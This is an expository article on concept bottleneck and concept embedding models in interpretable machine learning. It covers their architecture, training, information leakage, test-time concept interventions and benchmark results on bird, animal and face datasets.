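# Concept embedding models: how they predict through named concepts, and where they fall short

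## Concept bottleneck models and the information they lose

A concept embedding model (CEM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two stages. It first estimates which of a fixed set of human-named properties the input has, then predicts a label from those estimates. It is a variant of the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which has the same two stages but passes a single number for each property to the second stage. A CEM passes a vector for each property instead, to address limits of the CBM. Both belong to interpretable machine learning, the attempt to build models whose predictions people can follow and correct.

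An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to a label, and its intermediate values have no agreed meaning. A radiologist who doubts such a network's grading of a knee X-ray cannot check whether a bone spur influenced the grade, or correct the network if the apparent spur is a flaw in the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts from this case. Researchers had already tried predicting through named attributes in 2009, to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks then overtook those systems in accuracy. The 2020 paper added a simple recipe for turning a modern network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a systematic study of what happens when people correct its concepts.

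### Concepts, encoder and head

A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as "white wings", that many inputs share and that is relevant to the task. In bird identification, each training example is a triple (x, c, y): a photograph x, a list c of zeros and ones with one entry per concept, and the species y. For a crow, the entry for "black wings" is 1 and the entry for "white wings" is 0. The first part of the network, the concept encoder g, maps the photograph to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second part, the head f, maps those predictions to a species, ŷ = f(ĉ).

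The head receives only ĉ, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck". In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, everything in a photograph that affects the predicted species has to pass through 112 numbers. They build such a model by taking an existing image network, resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept, and adding a loss that pulls each neuron's output towards its concept's label. The head for birds is a single linear layer, so a person can read off how much each concept counts for each species. The model needs concept labels only during training, but they are still expensive. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, name the human labour of annotation as the main obstacle to using these models at scale.

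An intervention is a person's correction of a predicted concept at test time. For example, if the model gives "white wings" a low score but a birdwatcher can see white wings, she sets the score to 1. The head then predicts again from the corrected scores.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Let Lc measure the error in the concepts and Ly the error in the task label, each summed over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures.

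- Independent training fits the encoder by minimising Lc(g(x), c) and, separately, fits the head by minimising Ly(f(c), y). The head learns from true concepts, although at test time it has to work with predicted ones.
- Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way and then freezes it. The head learns from the encoder's output, by minimising Ly(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λLc(g(x), c). The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

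As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, which doesn't tie the neurons to their named concepts. When λ is very large, joint training is close to sequential training.

The independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of the test bird photographs and the joint model 19.9 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for a standard network without concepts. On knee X-rays, all three versions had a slightly lower error than the standard network. Independent training gave the best X-ray results when the experimenters replaced all ten concepts with their true values, but slightly worse results when they replaced none. The results without replacement are worse because the head learns from clean labels but then receives noisy predictions, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) also lists as the main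 weakness of independent training. With joint training, by contrast, substituting the true concepts slightly increased the X-ray model's error when λ was set too low.

### Hard, soft and logit concepts

The number that represents a concept can take three forms. A hard concept is 0 or 1. A soft concept is a probability between 0 and 1. A logit is the unbounded score that the network computes before the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability. A logit of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9.

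The meanings of "hard" and "soft" vary slightly between papers. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) classes a CBM as hard or soft by what its head accepts at test time. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve "hard" for independently trained models with binary concepts and "soft" for jointly trained models with probabilities. The founding CEM paper calls binary concept values "Boolean" and probabilities "fuzzy".

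The form in which a concept is passed to the head affects interventions. A person can correct a hard or soft concept by setting it to 0 or 1, but the logits for those probabilities are infinite. For their bird model, Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected logit to the 5th percentile of its training values when the concept was absent and to the 95th when it was present. When they passed probabilities to the head instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, but interventions worked better.

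### When the concepts do not settle the answer

A concept set is complete for a task if the true concept values determine the label, and incomplete otherwise. One can test this in practice by training a head to predict the label from the true concept values and measuring its accuracy. Parisini and colleagues recommend doing this before building anything else, and trying several kinds of head, because low accuracy may result from a head that is too simple.

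A small example from Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, shows what incompleteness costs. Three independent signs are each positive half the time, and the label is 1 when at least two of them are positive. Suppose only the first two signs have concept labels. In half of all cases they agree, and the label follows. In the other half they disagree, the third sign decides, and any guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75 per cent, which is what a network trained on the true values of the two signs reached. (The paper puts the ceiling at about 83 per cent, an arithmetical slip.)

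Mutual information measures the same shortfall in bits. It is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H is entropy. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. In the example, the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the two known signs remove all of it half the time and none otherwise, so their mutual information with the label is half a bit.

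The input may show the third sign, but if each number indicates only whether its own concept is present, the bottleneck cannot represent that sign, and a better encoder cannot help. Soft concepts are less restrictive because a probability can carry more information than "present" or "absent". With λ at 0.1 or below, the jointly trained model of Mahinpei and colleagues exceeded 90 per cent accuracy with just two soft concepts, but only because the two numbers also carried information about the third sign, an effect called leakage. At large values of λ, the accuracy dropped again. A model with one number per concept therefore either loses accuracy or lets its numbers encode more than the concepts they are named after.

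### The datasets

Most experiments on CEMs use the same few image datasets. One of them, CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Non-expert crowdworkers marked 312 attributes on each photograph. Because their answers were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, for example, all crows were labeled as having them. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. As a result, all birds of a species share one list of concept labels, even where females or young birds look different. This also makes completeness easy to achieve, because the 200 lists only need to differ enough for the head to separate them.

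AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts, again with one profile per class. The concepts for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, are deliberately incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, took eight yes-or-no facial attributes and made each of their 2⁸ = 256 combinations a class. They gave the models only six of the eight attributes as concepts, so even when a model gets all six right, four classes remain possible.

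The other two datasets are wholly or partly synthetic. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) describes dSprites as 737,280 small black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. Because the true properties of each image are known exactly, researchers can define any concepts and tasks they like. Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in colour. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) uses a version with ten digit concepts and ten colour concepts, in which each digit is paired with one colour, so either can be inferred from the other.

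### What incompleteness costs on real images

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss by training the same kinds of model on full and reduced concept sets. They cut CUB from 112 concepts to 22 and AwA2 from 85 to 9. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly before any intervention. Its third column gives the results for a linear head that receives the true concept values.

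| Dataset | Concepts | Head on true concepts | Hard CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, complete | 112 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| CUB, reduced | 22 | 84.9 | 47.9 | 64.8 |
| AwA2, complete | 85 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| AwA2, reduced | 9 | 76.2 | 68.2 | 91.9 |

With complete concept sets, the vectors add almost no accuracy, and the two designs score within a percentage point of each other. With reduced sets, the hard CBM falls 17 points behind the CEM on birds and nearly 24 on animals. In the last row, the CEM beats even a head given perfect values for the nine concepts, so its accuracy must come partly from information outside them.

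On CelebA, using soft concepts instead of hard ones closed little of the accuracy gap between a hard CBM and a CEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report 24.2 per cent accuracy with hard concepts, 25.1 with soft ones and 30.6 for the CEM. A network without concept supervision reached 26.8.

Vectors can improve accuracy even when no concepts are missing. In another test by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the label was 1 when exactly one of two concepts was present. The two concepts fully determine this label, yet hard and soft CBMs scored about 51 per cent, no better than chance, while the CEM scored 99 per cent. A linear head cannot compute "exactly one of two" from two numbers, however accurate they are. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) conclude more generally that a model with a simple head will use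 any extra channel it has, even when the concepts suffice. A gain in accuracy from a richer bottleneck therefore does not prove that the concept set was incomplete.

### Hybrid models and the bypass problem

A hybrid CBM makes room for missing concepts by adding neurons without concept labels beside the labelled ones, and the head takes both as input. The extra neurons have no labels to learn from separately, so the model has to be trained jointly. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their three-sign example, hoping that one extra neuron would learn to represent the third sign. But what the neuron encoded varied from one training run to the next, and in some runs it held information about the first two signs instead.

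The remedy works for accuracy without interventions. The hybrid in the CelebA comparison reached 30.2 per cent, almost level with the CEM. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that interventions barely changed the accuracy of hybrids, and that after several corrections even ordinary CBMs were more accurate than hybrids.

This happens because a correction overwrites the number for one concept but leaves the unlabelled neurons unchanged. They still carry whatever the encoder extracted from the image, including the evidence that led to the wrong label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes the same property in its own design, where the extra channel keeps its predicted value when someone corrects a concept. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which a single unlabelled neuron encodes the class, so a linear head can rely on that neuron alone and ignore the concepts.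 The hybrids in the CUB comparison had ample capacity for this, with 1,680 unlabelled neurons and 112 labelled ones. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct path from input to label would prevent clean interventions on a single concept.

How serious the problem is depends on the size of the extra channel and on how the model is trained. Marcou and colleagues tested a more complex model related to the hybrid, in which correcting a concept also shifts the unlabelled variables that correlate with it. On the reduced CUB set, the model still responded to corrections with 20 such variables, but with 500 its accuracy barely changed however many concepts they corrected. It responded at both sizes when they added a loss that penalises wrong label predictions made after all concepts are set to their true values.

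## How a concept embedding model turns an input into a prediction

A hybrid CBM puts its extra numbers beside the concepts, so correcting a concept does not change them. In the CEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead gave each concept a vector of m numbers, and the head receives only those vectors. For birds they chose m = 16, so the 112 concepts supply 1,792 numbers, the same number as in the hybrid they compared it with.

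### From photograph to label

A CEM starts with an ordinary image network ψ, which turns the photograph x into a latent code, a list of numbers that all concepts share:

h = ψ(x)

In the 2022 experiments on photographs, ψ was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, with its last layer resized so that h had 16 numbers.

Each concept has two generators of its own, each a single layer. One computes an "on" vector, which should represent the concept as present in this photograph. The other computes an "off" vector, which should represent it as absent:

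onᵢ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺)

offᵢ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻)

Training sets the weights W and b. The function a is a "leaky ReLU", which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. The model computes both vectors for every photograph, so even an all-black crow gets an "on" vector for "white wings".

A scoring function then takes the two vectors, joined end to end, and returns the probability that the concept is present:

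pᵢ = σ(w·[onᵢ, offᵢ] + b)

This is the concept score that the user sees. All concepts share the same w and b, which reduces the number of parameters. The generators for "white wings" and "long beak" must therefore produce vectors that let the same weights separate presence from absence for both concepts.

The score determines how much of each vector goes into the concept's final vector:

vᵢ = pᵢ·onᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·offᵢ

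When the model is sure that the concept is present, vᵢ is almost equal to the "on" vector. When it is sure of the opposite, vᵢ is almost equal to the "off" vector. The model joins the k mixed vectors into one bottleneck of k·m numbers, v = [v₁, …, v_k], and passes it to the head, a single linear layer:

ŷ = softmax(Uv + d)

For each species, the head computes a weighted sum of the k·m numbers and adds a constant. The softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The concept scores affect the label only through the mixing step, because the head doesn't take them as inputs.

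### One concept in numbers

Take a concept with m = 2 whose vectors for some photograph are on = (2, 0) and off = (0, 1). Let the shared scoring weights be (1, 0, 0, −4.2), with no constant. The weighted sum is 2 − 4.2 = −2.2, and the sigmoid turns it into a score of about 0.1. The mixture is

0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9).

If the head's weights for one species are (1, −1), the concept adds 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 to that species' sum. It would add 2 if its score were 1, and −1 if its score were 0.

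Suppose a second photograph gives the same "on" vector but an "off" vector of (3, 1). The scoring weight for the coordinate that changed is zero, so the user again sees a score of 0.1. But the mixture is now (2.9, 0.9), and the concept adds 2.0 to the same species instead of −0.7. Equal scores for a concept can therefore make different contributions in a CEM, which cannot happen in a scalar CBM with a linear head.

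With a linear head, longer vectors add capacity only because they vary between photographs in ways that the score does not capture. If a concept had the same two vectors for every input, its contribution in the first example would always be −1 + 3p, a constant plus a multiple of the score. A soft CBM with a linear head can compute that from the score alone.

### The training loss

All parts of the model train together. The loss for one example is

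L = Ltask(y, ŷ) + α·Lconcept(c, p),

and training minimises its average over the data. The task term is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The concept term applies the same idea to each concept, −[cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]. A score of 0.1 costs about 0.11 if the concept is absent and 2.3 if it is present. The weight α has the same role as λ in the joint training of ordinary CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 for birds and 1 for faces, and they gave rare concept labels more weight. During training they also replaced a random quarter of the scores with the true labels, to prepare the model for corrections.

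The mixing formula determines how much each generator learns from a photograph. In the gradient of the task loss, pᵢ multiplies the part for the "on" vector and 1 − pᵢ multiplies the part for the "off" vector. Photographs with a high score for white wings therefore mostly train the "on" generator, and those with a low score mostly train the "off" generator. The concept loss depends only on the scores. Parisini and colleagues point out that no term directly supervises the mixed vectors, so the vectors can carry any amount of other information about the label as long as the "on" and "off" vectors together predict the concept.

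Later papers define the model more broadly. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a CEM as any model whose head receives one representation per concept, where a further function maps each representation to a score between 0 and 1. Under this definition, every CBM is a CEM whose representations are single numbers, but a "CBM" that passes logits counts only as a CEM. The 2022 design fits the definition if one treats the pair of "on" and "off" vectors as the representation and the mixing as part of the head. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which defends extra information as an answer to incomplete concept sets, uses the names the other way round. It calls the general model a CBM with m numbers per concept, and the original CBM is the case m = 1.

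### How a linear head can solve XOR

The "exactly one of two" task from the previous section, usually called XOR, shows what the mixing step adds. Each input is a point (x₁, x₂) drawn at random from the unit square. Concept 1 is present if x₁ is above 0.5, and concept 2 if x₂ is above 0.5.

A linear head on the two true concepts predicts 1 when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive. The label is 1 when exactly one concept is present, so the head needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The label is 0 when neither or both are present, so the head also needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. Some weights get three of the four cases right, which would give 75 per cent accuracy, but the scalar CBMs stayed at 51 per cent. The cross-entropy loss can explain the gap. When the four cases are equally common, a linear head on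 the true concepts minimises this loss at w₁ = w₂ = b = 0, where it gives each label a probability of one half.

A CEM with two numbers per concept can solve the task exactly. Let the latent code be the input itself, h = (x₁, x₂), and give concept 1 the vectors

on₁ = (1 − x₂, x₁) and off₁ = (x₂, x₁).

A one-layer generator can produce both, because each coordinate is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant and is never negative. The scoring function uses only the second coordinate, for example p₁ = σ(20x₁ − 10), which is above one half exactly when concept 1 is present. The head uses only the first coordinate of the mixture,

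p₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − p₁)x₂,

and predicts 1 when it exceeds 0.5.

At the point (0.8, 0.3), only concept 1 is present. Its score is 0.998, the first coordinate of the mixture is about 0.70, and the head correctly predicts 1. At (0.8, 0.9), both concepts are present, the coordinate is about 0.10, and the head correctly predicts 0. This works everywhere because the coordinate minus 0.5 equals (x₂ − 0.5)(1 − 2p₁), which is positive exactly when one concept is present and the other is absent. The head is still linear. The multiplication that the task requires happens in the mixing step, where a score is multiplied by a vector that varies with the input.

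This works only if the vector for concept 1 also encodes concept 2. Its first coordinate is close to x₂ or to 1 − x₂, and its second coordinate shows which, so one can recover concept 2 from concept 1's vector. The model needs a separate vector for concept 2 only to produce that concept's score, and the head can give that vector zero weight. A user who sees two correct scores and a correct label might wrongly conclude that the head combined the two scores.

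The construction proves that the architecture permits this solution, but a trained model may learn a different one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 128 numbers per concept for this task, rather than two.

A less opaque remedy for this particular task is to give a linear head the product c₁c₂ as a third input. The label equals c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, so the head could then solve the task without either concept having to carry information about the other. But the designer would have to know which product to add, and 112 concepts have 6,216 pairs. A small non-linear head could learn the product, though its weights would be harder to interpret.

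The XOR result therefore reflects the limits of linear heads as much as those of scalar concepts. Linear heads also lose accuracy on less extreme tasks. When Parisini and colleagues added non-linear terms to the labels of three synthetic datasets, the accuracy of a linear head on the true concepts fell from 100 per cent to between 69 and 86 per cent.

### The 2022 results

The founding paper includes two more synthetic tasks. In the first, Trigonometry, three hidden numbers generate the input, and the concepts are the signs of those numbers. The label is whether the sum of the first two numbers is positive. When those two have opposite signs, the label depends on their sizes, which the concepts omit, so a model that predicts from the true concepts alone can reach only about 75 per cent accuracy.

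In the second, Dot, two hidden arrows in a plane generate the input. Each concept records which side of a fixed line one arrow is on, and the label is whether the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees. A model given only the true concepts can again reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. Here it needs a non-linear head to do so, because the best guess depends on whether the arrows are on the same side of the line, which is again an XOR problem.

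The table gives the percentage of correct labels in 2022, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | No concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

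On Trigonometry, the soft CBM does as well as the CEM. One number per concept is enough there, because a probability can rise smoothly with the hidden number and so encode its size as well as its sign. On Dot, both scalar models perform at chance, and both models with extra capacity come close to the unrestricted network.

The CEM's lead over the soft CBM on birds is less certain than the averages suggest, because its 95 per cent interval (75.9 to 78.1) slightly overlaps the soft CBM's (70.4 to 76.3). All the concept-based models had similar concept accuracy, so better recognition of the named concepts does not explain the differences in label accuracy.

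With only a random quarter of those concepts (28 of 112), the CEM still classified 76.8 per cent of the birds correctly, with a concept accuracy of 95.5 per cent. The hybrid scored 77.2 and 95.3 per cent. The 2022 results give little reason to prefer a CEM to a hybrid on accuracy alone, and the reason to prefer one is how it responds to corrections.

### The comparison in 2025

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained these models again as baselines for MixCEM, a new design that limits the extra information when the model is unsure of a concept. They used a ResNet-34 for CelebA and a ResNet-18 for every other dataset, and gave the methods similar tuning budgets. CUB's concepts fall into 28 groups, such as "bill shape" and "breast colour". For the reduced version of CUB, they kept 7 of these groups, which left 22 concepts.

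The table gives label accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The number after each slash is the concept AUC, which is the chance, in per cent, that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, averaged over concepts. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

| Dataset | Concepts | No concepts | Soft CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.18 | 70.97 / 89.80 | 76.67 / 89.60 |
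| CUB, reduced | 22 | 71.42 | 56.46 / 88.15 | 74.42 / 89.35 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 89.20 | 87.52 / 94.42 | 91.07 / 94.84 |
| AwA2, reduced | 9 | 89.33 | 76.28 / 93.25 | 90.12 / 96.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 80.79 | 76.97 / 73.99 | 80.05 / 73.67 |
| CelebA | 6 | 25.39 | 24.18 / 80.12 | 34.89 / 87.79 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. A vision-language model generated its concept labels, so they are noisy, and this may explain the low AUCs.

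The CEM has higher label accuracy than the soft CBM on every dataset. The gap is widest where concepts are missing, at 18 points on the reduced CUB set, 14 on the reduced AwA2 set and almost 11 on CelebA. Their concept AUCs are within about half a point of each other on the three larger concept sets. The CEM scores higher on the three smaller sets, but clearly so only on CelebA. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that CEMs have higher concept and task accuracy on CUB and AwA2, but score lower on its measure of concept integrity, which assesses the representations behind the concept scores.

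On CelebA, the CEM beats the network without concepts by more than nine points. This gain seems to require both concept labels and extra capacity. The soft CBM trained on the same labels but reached only 24.18 per cent, so labels alone cannot explain the gain. Extra capacity alone cannot explain it either, because the network without concepts had the same architecture as the hybrid CBM, which reached 35.43 per cent. A model can learn a good deal about how the classes are built from labels for six of the eight attributes, but it also needs capacity to represent the other two.

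The 2025 team chose each concept-based model's settings by its accuracy over a whole series of corrections, so the figures before any correction may not be the best each design can reach.

### How far to trust the bird results

The CEM's accuracy lead on the full CUB set varies a great deal between experiments. It was 5.7 points over a soft CBM in 2025, but only 0.9 points over a hard CBM in the 2026 experiments of Marcou and colleagues. On the 22-concept sets, the corresponding leads were 18.0 and 16.9 points. The lead on these sets was far more stable than the CEM's own accuracy, which differed by almost ten points between the two papers.

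Longer training alone can improve a CBM's accuracy by more than a CEM's lead over it on the full concept set. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a jointly trained soft CBM scored 70.8 per cent on CUB after 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and 79.5 per cent after 1,000. Its concept accuracy hardly changed, from 95.6 to 95.7 per cent. The ordinary CBM's 79.5 per cent is higher than the CEM results from 2022 and 2025, which used at most 300 and 150 epochs respectively. These results do not show that a CEM is more accurate than a well-trained CBM when the concept set is complete.

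In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-wide concept labels used for training on the CUB dataset with annotators' labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. The species-wide labels are enough to identify every bird, but the best classifier given the labels for each photograph identified only 37.5 per cent. Annotator errors explain some of the shortfall, and photographs can show more detail than yes-or-no labels record, so a model using only visible concepts could score somewhat higher. Still, models that score above 70 per cent probably use much more than the visible concepts. Saralajew and colleagues also found that a CEM's predictions cannot be reconstructed from its displayed scores, and they advise against reading much into differences in CUB accuracy.

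A CEM's vectors do not always make up for a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested CEMs on a synthetic task about robots, with foot shape left out of the concept list. For robots with types of foot that the model had not seen in training, a simple classifier fitted on their vectors could recover the foot shape with 99 per cent accuracy. But a classifier fitted on robots with familiar feet was only 30 to 90 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the foot shape, but in a form that did not reliably carry over from the training examples, which are all that a CEM's head learns from. Even with perfect corrections of the listed concepts, the CEM did not outperform a network without concepts.

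### The cost in parameters and time

If the latent code has length n and there are L classes, a CEM adds 2km(n + 1) parameters to the image network in its generators, 2m + 1 in the shared scoring function and L(km + 1) in the head. For the 2022 bird model, with k = 112, m = n = 16 and L = 200, that is 60,928 + 33 + 358,600, or about 420,000. The head of a scalar CBM for the same task has 22,600. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so the CEM adds about 2 per cent.

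The generators have far more parameters when the latent code is long. In 2025 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the 512 numbers from the ResNet's second-to-last layer as the latent code. The same formula then gives 1.8 million parameters for the bird generators and 2.2 million in all, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18.

A CEM is only slightly slower to train and use than a CBM. In experiments from 2022, each training pass through the bird or face data took less than 10 per cent longer than for an ordinary CBM, and the CEM did not need significantly more passes. In experiments from 2025, the CEM took 1.44 milliseconds to classify a bird, while the scalar CBM took 1.39 milliseconds.

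The vectors can also be short. In tests on CelebA and on CUB with a quarter of its concepts, accuracy levelled off at about 8 to 16 numbers per concept. On CUB, a CEM with only two numbers per concept trailed a network without concepts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The bird CEM's head is harder to read than a scalar CBM's because it has 16 weights, rather than one, for each pair of concept and species, and those weights apply to unnamed coordinates.

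## Correcting a concept at test time

A person corrects a CEM the same way they would correct a scalar CBM, by changing a concept score and letting the head predict again. But the correction has a different effect because a CEM's head receives vectors instead of scores.

### Overwriting a number or selecting a vector

In a scalar CBM with hard or soft concepts, an intervention on concept i replaces the score pᵢ with the true value cᵢ, which is 0 or 1. An intervention in a CEM makes the same replacement, and the mixing formula then sets the concept's vector to onᵢ if the score is 1 or offᵢ if it is 0. The vectors of all other concepts stay the same.

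Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write both operations as one formula. Let μᵢ be 1 if the person corrects concept i and 0 if she doesn't. Then

qᵢ = μᵢcᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)pᵢ

vᵢ = qᵢ·onᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)·offᵢ.

In a scalar CBM, the "on" vector is the number 1 and the "off" vector is the number 0 for every input, so vᵢ is qᵢ. A CEM computes both vectors from the photograph, and the person then supplies one bit that selects between them. If something in the photograph misled the network, both vectors may reflect it.

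Both photographs in the previous section's numerical example had a score of 0.1, but correcting it to 1 affects them differently. In the first, the correction raises the concept's contribution to the species' sum from −0.7 to 2. In the second, it changes the vector from (2.9, 0.9) to (2, 0) but leaves the contribution at 2. In a soft CBM with a linear head, the same correction always adds 0.9 times the concept's weight.

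When a person corrects every concept, the head of a scalar CBM receives only the list of true values, so it makes the same prediction for all photographs with the same list. The head of a CEM still receives k·m numbers that vary with the photograph.

A correction can also serve as a hint. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model processes the image. The radiologist would struggle to convey this by editing pixels.

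### Random corrections during training

The random replacement of scores during training, mentioned in the previous section, is called RandInt. For each concept and each training example, independently of the others, the model computes

vᵢ = cᵢ·onᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)·offᵢ with probability 0.25,

vᵢ = pᵢ·onᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·offᵢ with probability 0.75.

At test time it uses the predicted scores unless somebody corrects them.

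This helps because the score also determines how the two vectors share the task gradient. Suppose a bird has white wings but the model gives "white wings" a score of 0.1. Without RandInt, the "on" vector receives 10 per cent of the task gradient and the "off" vector 90 per cent, even though a correction would select the "on" vector. A CEM without RandInt therefore gives a vector the least task training on the photographs where a person would need it. When RandInt replaces the score, the whole task gradient goes to the "on" vector, so its average share in this example rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent. The concept loss continues to train both vectors through the score.

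Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the probability of 0.25 after trying several values on CUB. Higher values made corrections more effective, though this benefit levelled off at around 0.25, and slightly reduced accuracy when no corrections were made. Parisini and colleagues note that CEMs trained without RandInt respond only mildly to corrections.

RandInt doesn't help other designs in the same way. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added it to the other CBMs, it brought small improvements on CUB but reduced the accuracy of scalar CBMs after corrections on CelebA, where concepts are missing. In a scalar CBM, the replaced number is a constant, so the task loss cannot train the encoder through it, whereas in a CEM the task loss can still improve the selected vector. The scalar CBM's head may also learn to rely less on any single concept, as if training had randomly switched off some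 of its inputs.

This training can have a side effect that Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. In CEMs trained on CUB and on a small synthetic dataset, but not on three other datasets, they found that the vector matching a concept's true value was more informative about the label than the other vector. The effect was stronger when training replaced more scores. A possible reason is that when RandInt replaces the score for "white wings", the "on" generator receives a task gradient only from birds with white wings, so it learns to tell those species apart. A correction may then improve the prediction partly because it selects the vector that better identifies the species, regardless of how much weight the head gives to white wings themselves.

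### Correct values on birds and faces

In almost all experiments on interventions, a program takes the place of the expert and replaces scores with the labels in the dataset. For CUB, it corrects all the concepts in a group together, because the concepts in a group are mutually exclusive. For example, a bird whose wings are mainly white gets a 1 for "white wings" and a 0 for the other wing colours.

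In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concept groups in this way. The CEM's accuracy rose strongly on both CUB and CelebA, unlike the hybrid's. The 2023 experiments repeated the comparison without hybrids. The table shows label accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, after correcting a given share of the concept groups, chosen at random. The soft CBM was trained jointly.

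| Dataset | Model | None | 25% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | Soft CBM | 75.0 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| | Independent CBM | 60.3 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 99.0 |
| | CEM | 79.0 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | Soft CBM | 59.7 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| | Independent CBM | 44.8 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 69.5 |
| | CEM | 75.5 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 91.5 |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | Soft CBM | 24.2 | 25.2 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
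| | Independent CBM | 24.3 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| | CEM | 31.0 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 48.1 |

With the full set of bird concepts, the CEM starts ahead but gains least from corrections. Once half the groups are correct, both scalar models are more accurate than the CEM. In the 2022 paper's appendix, independently trained CBMs also tended to respond better than the CEM to correct concept values on CUB.

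The CEM's advantage appears when the concept set is incomplete. With 22 bird concepts, an independent CBM reached 69.5 per cent when every concept was corrected, so that its head received the true values, while the CEM reached 91.5 per cent. Part of this gap may come from how the head was trained, since Marcou and colleagues got 84.9 per cent from a linear head on the true values of a 22-concept set. On CelebA, the scalar models reached only 29.4 per cent even with all six concepts corrected. The CEM reached 48.1 per cent, which required information about the two unlabelled attributes that only the selected vectors could supply.

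The figures for CUB overstate what a birdwatcher could achieve by correcting concepts. The "true" values are species-wide labels, so correcting every concept gives the head values that encode the species. A person who marks only what she sees in the photograph would supply less information, and some of her marks would conflict with the labels used to train the head.

### Wrong values

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also deliberately set concepts to the wrong value. Hard and soft CBMs quickly lost accuracy. The CEM lost little accuracy after a few errors but declined as they accumulated, while the hybrid was hardly affected. They count the CEM's tolerance as a strength, since experts make mistakes, and suggest that the wrongly selected vector still carries useful information about the label.

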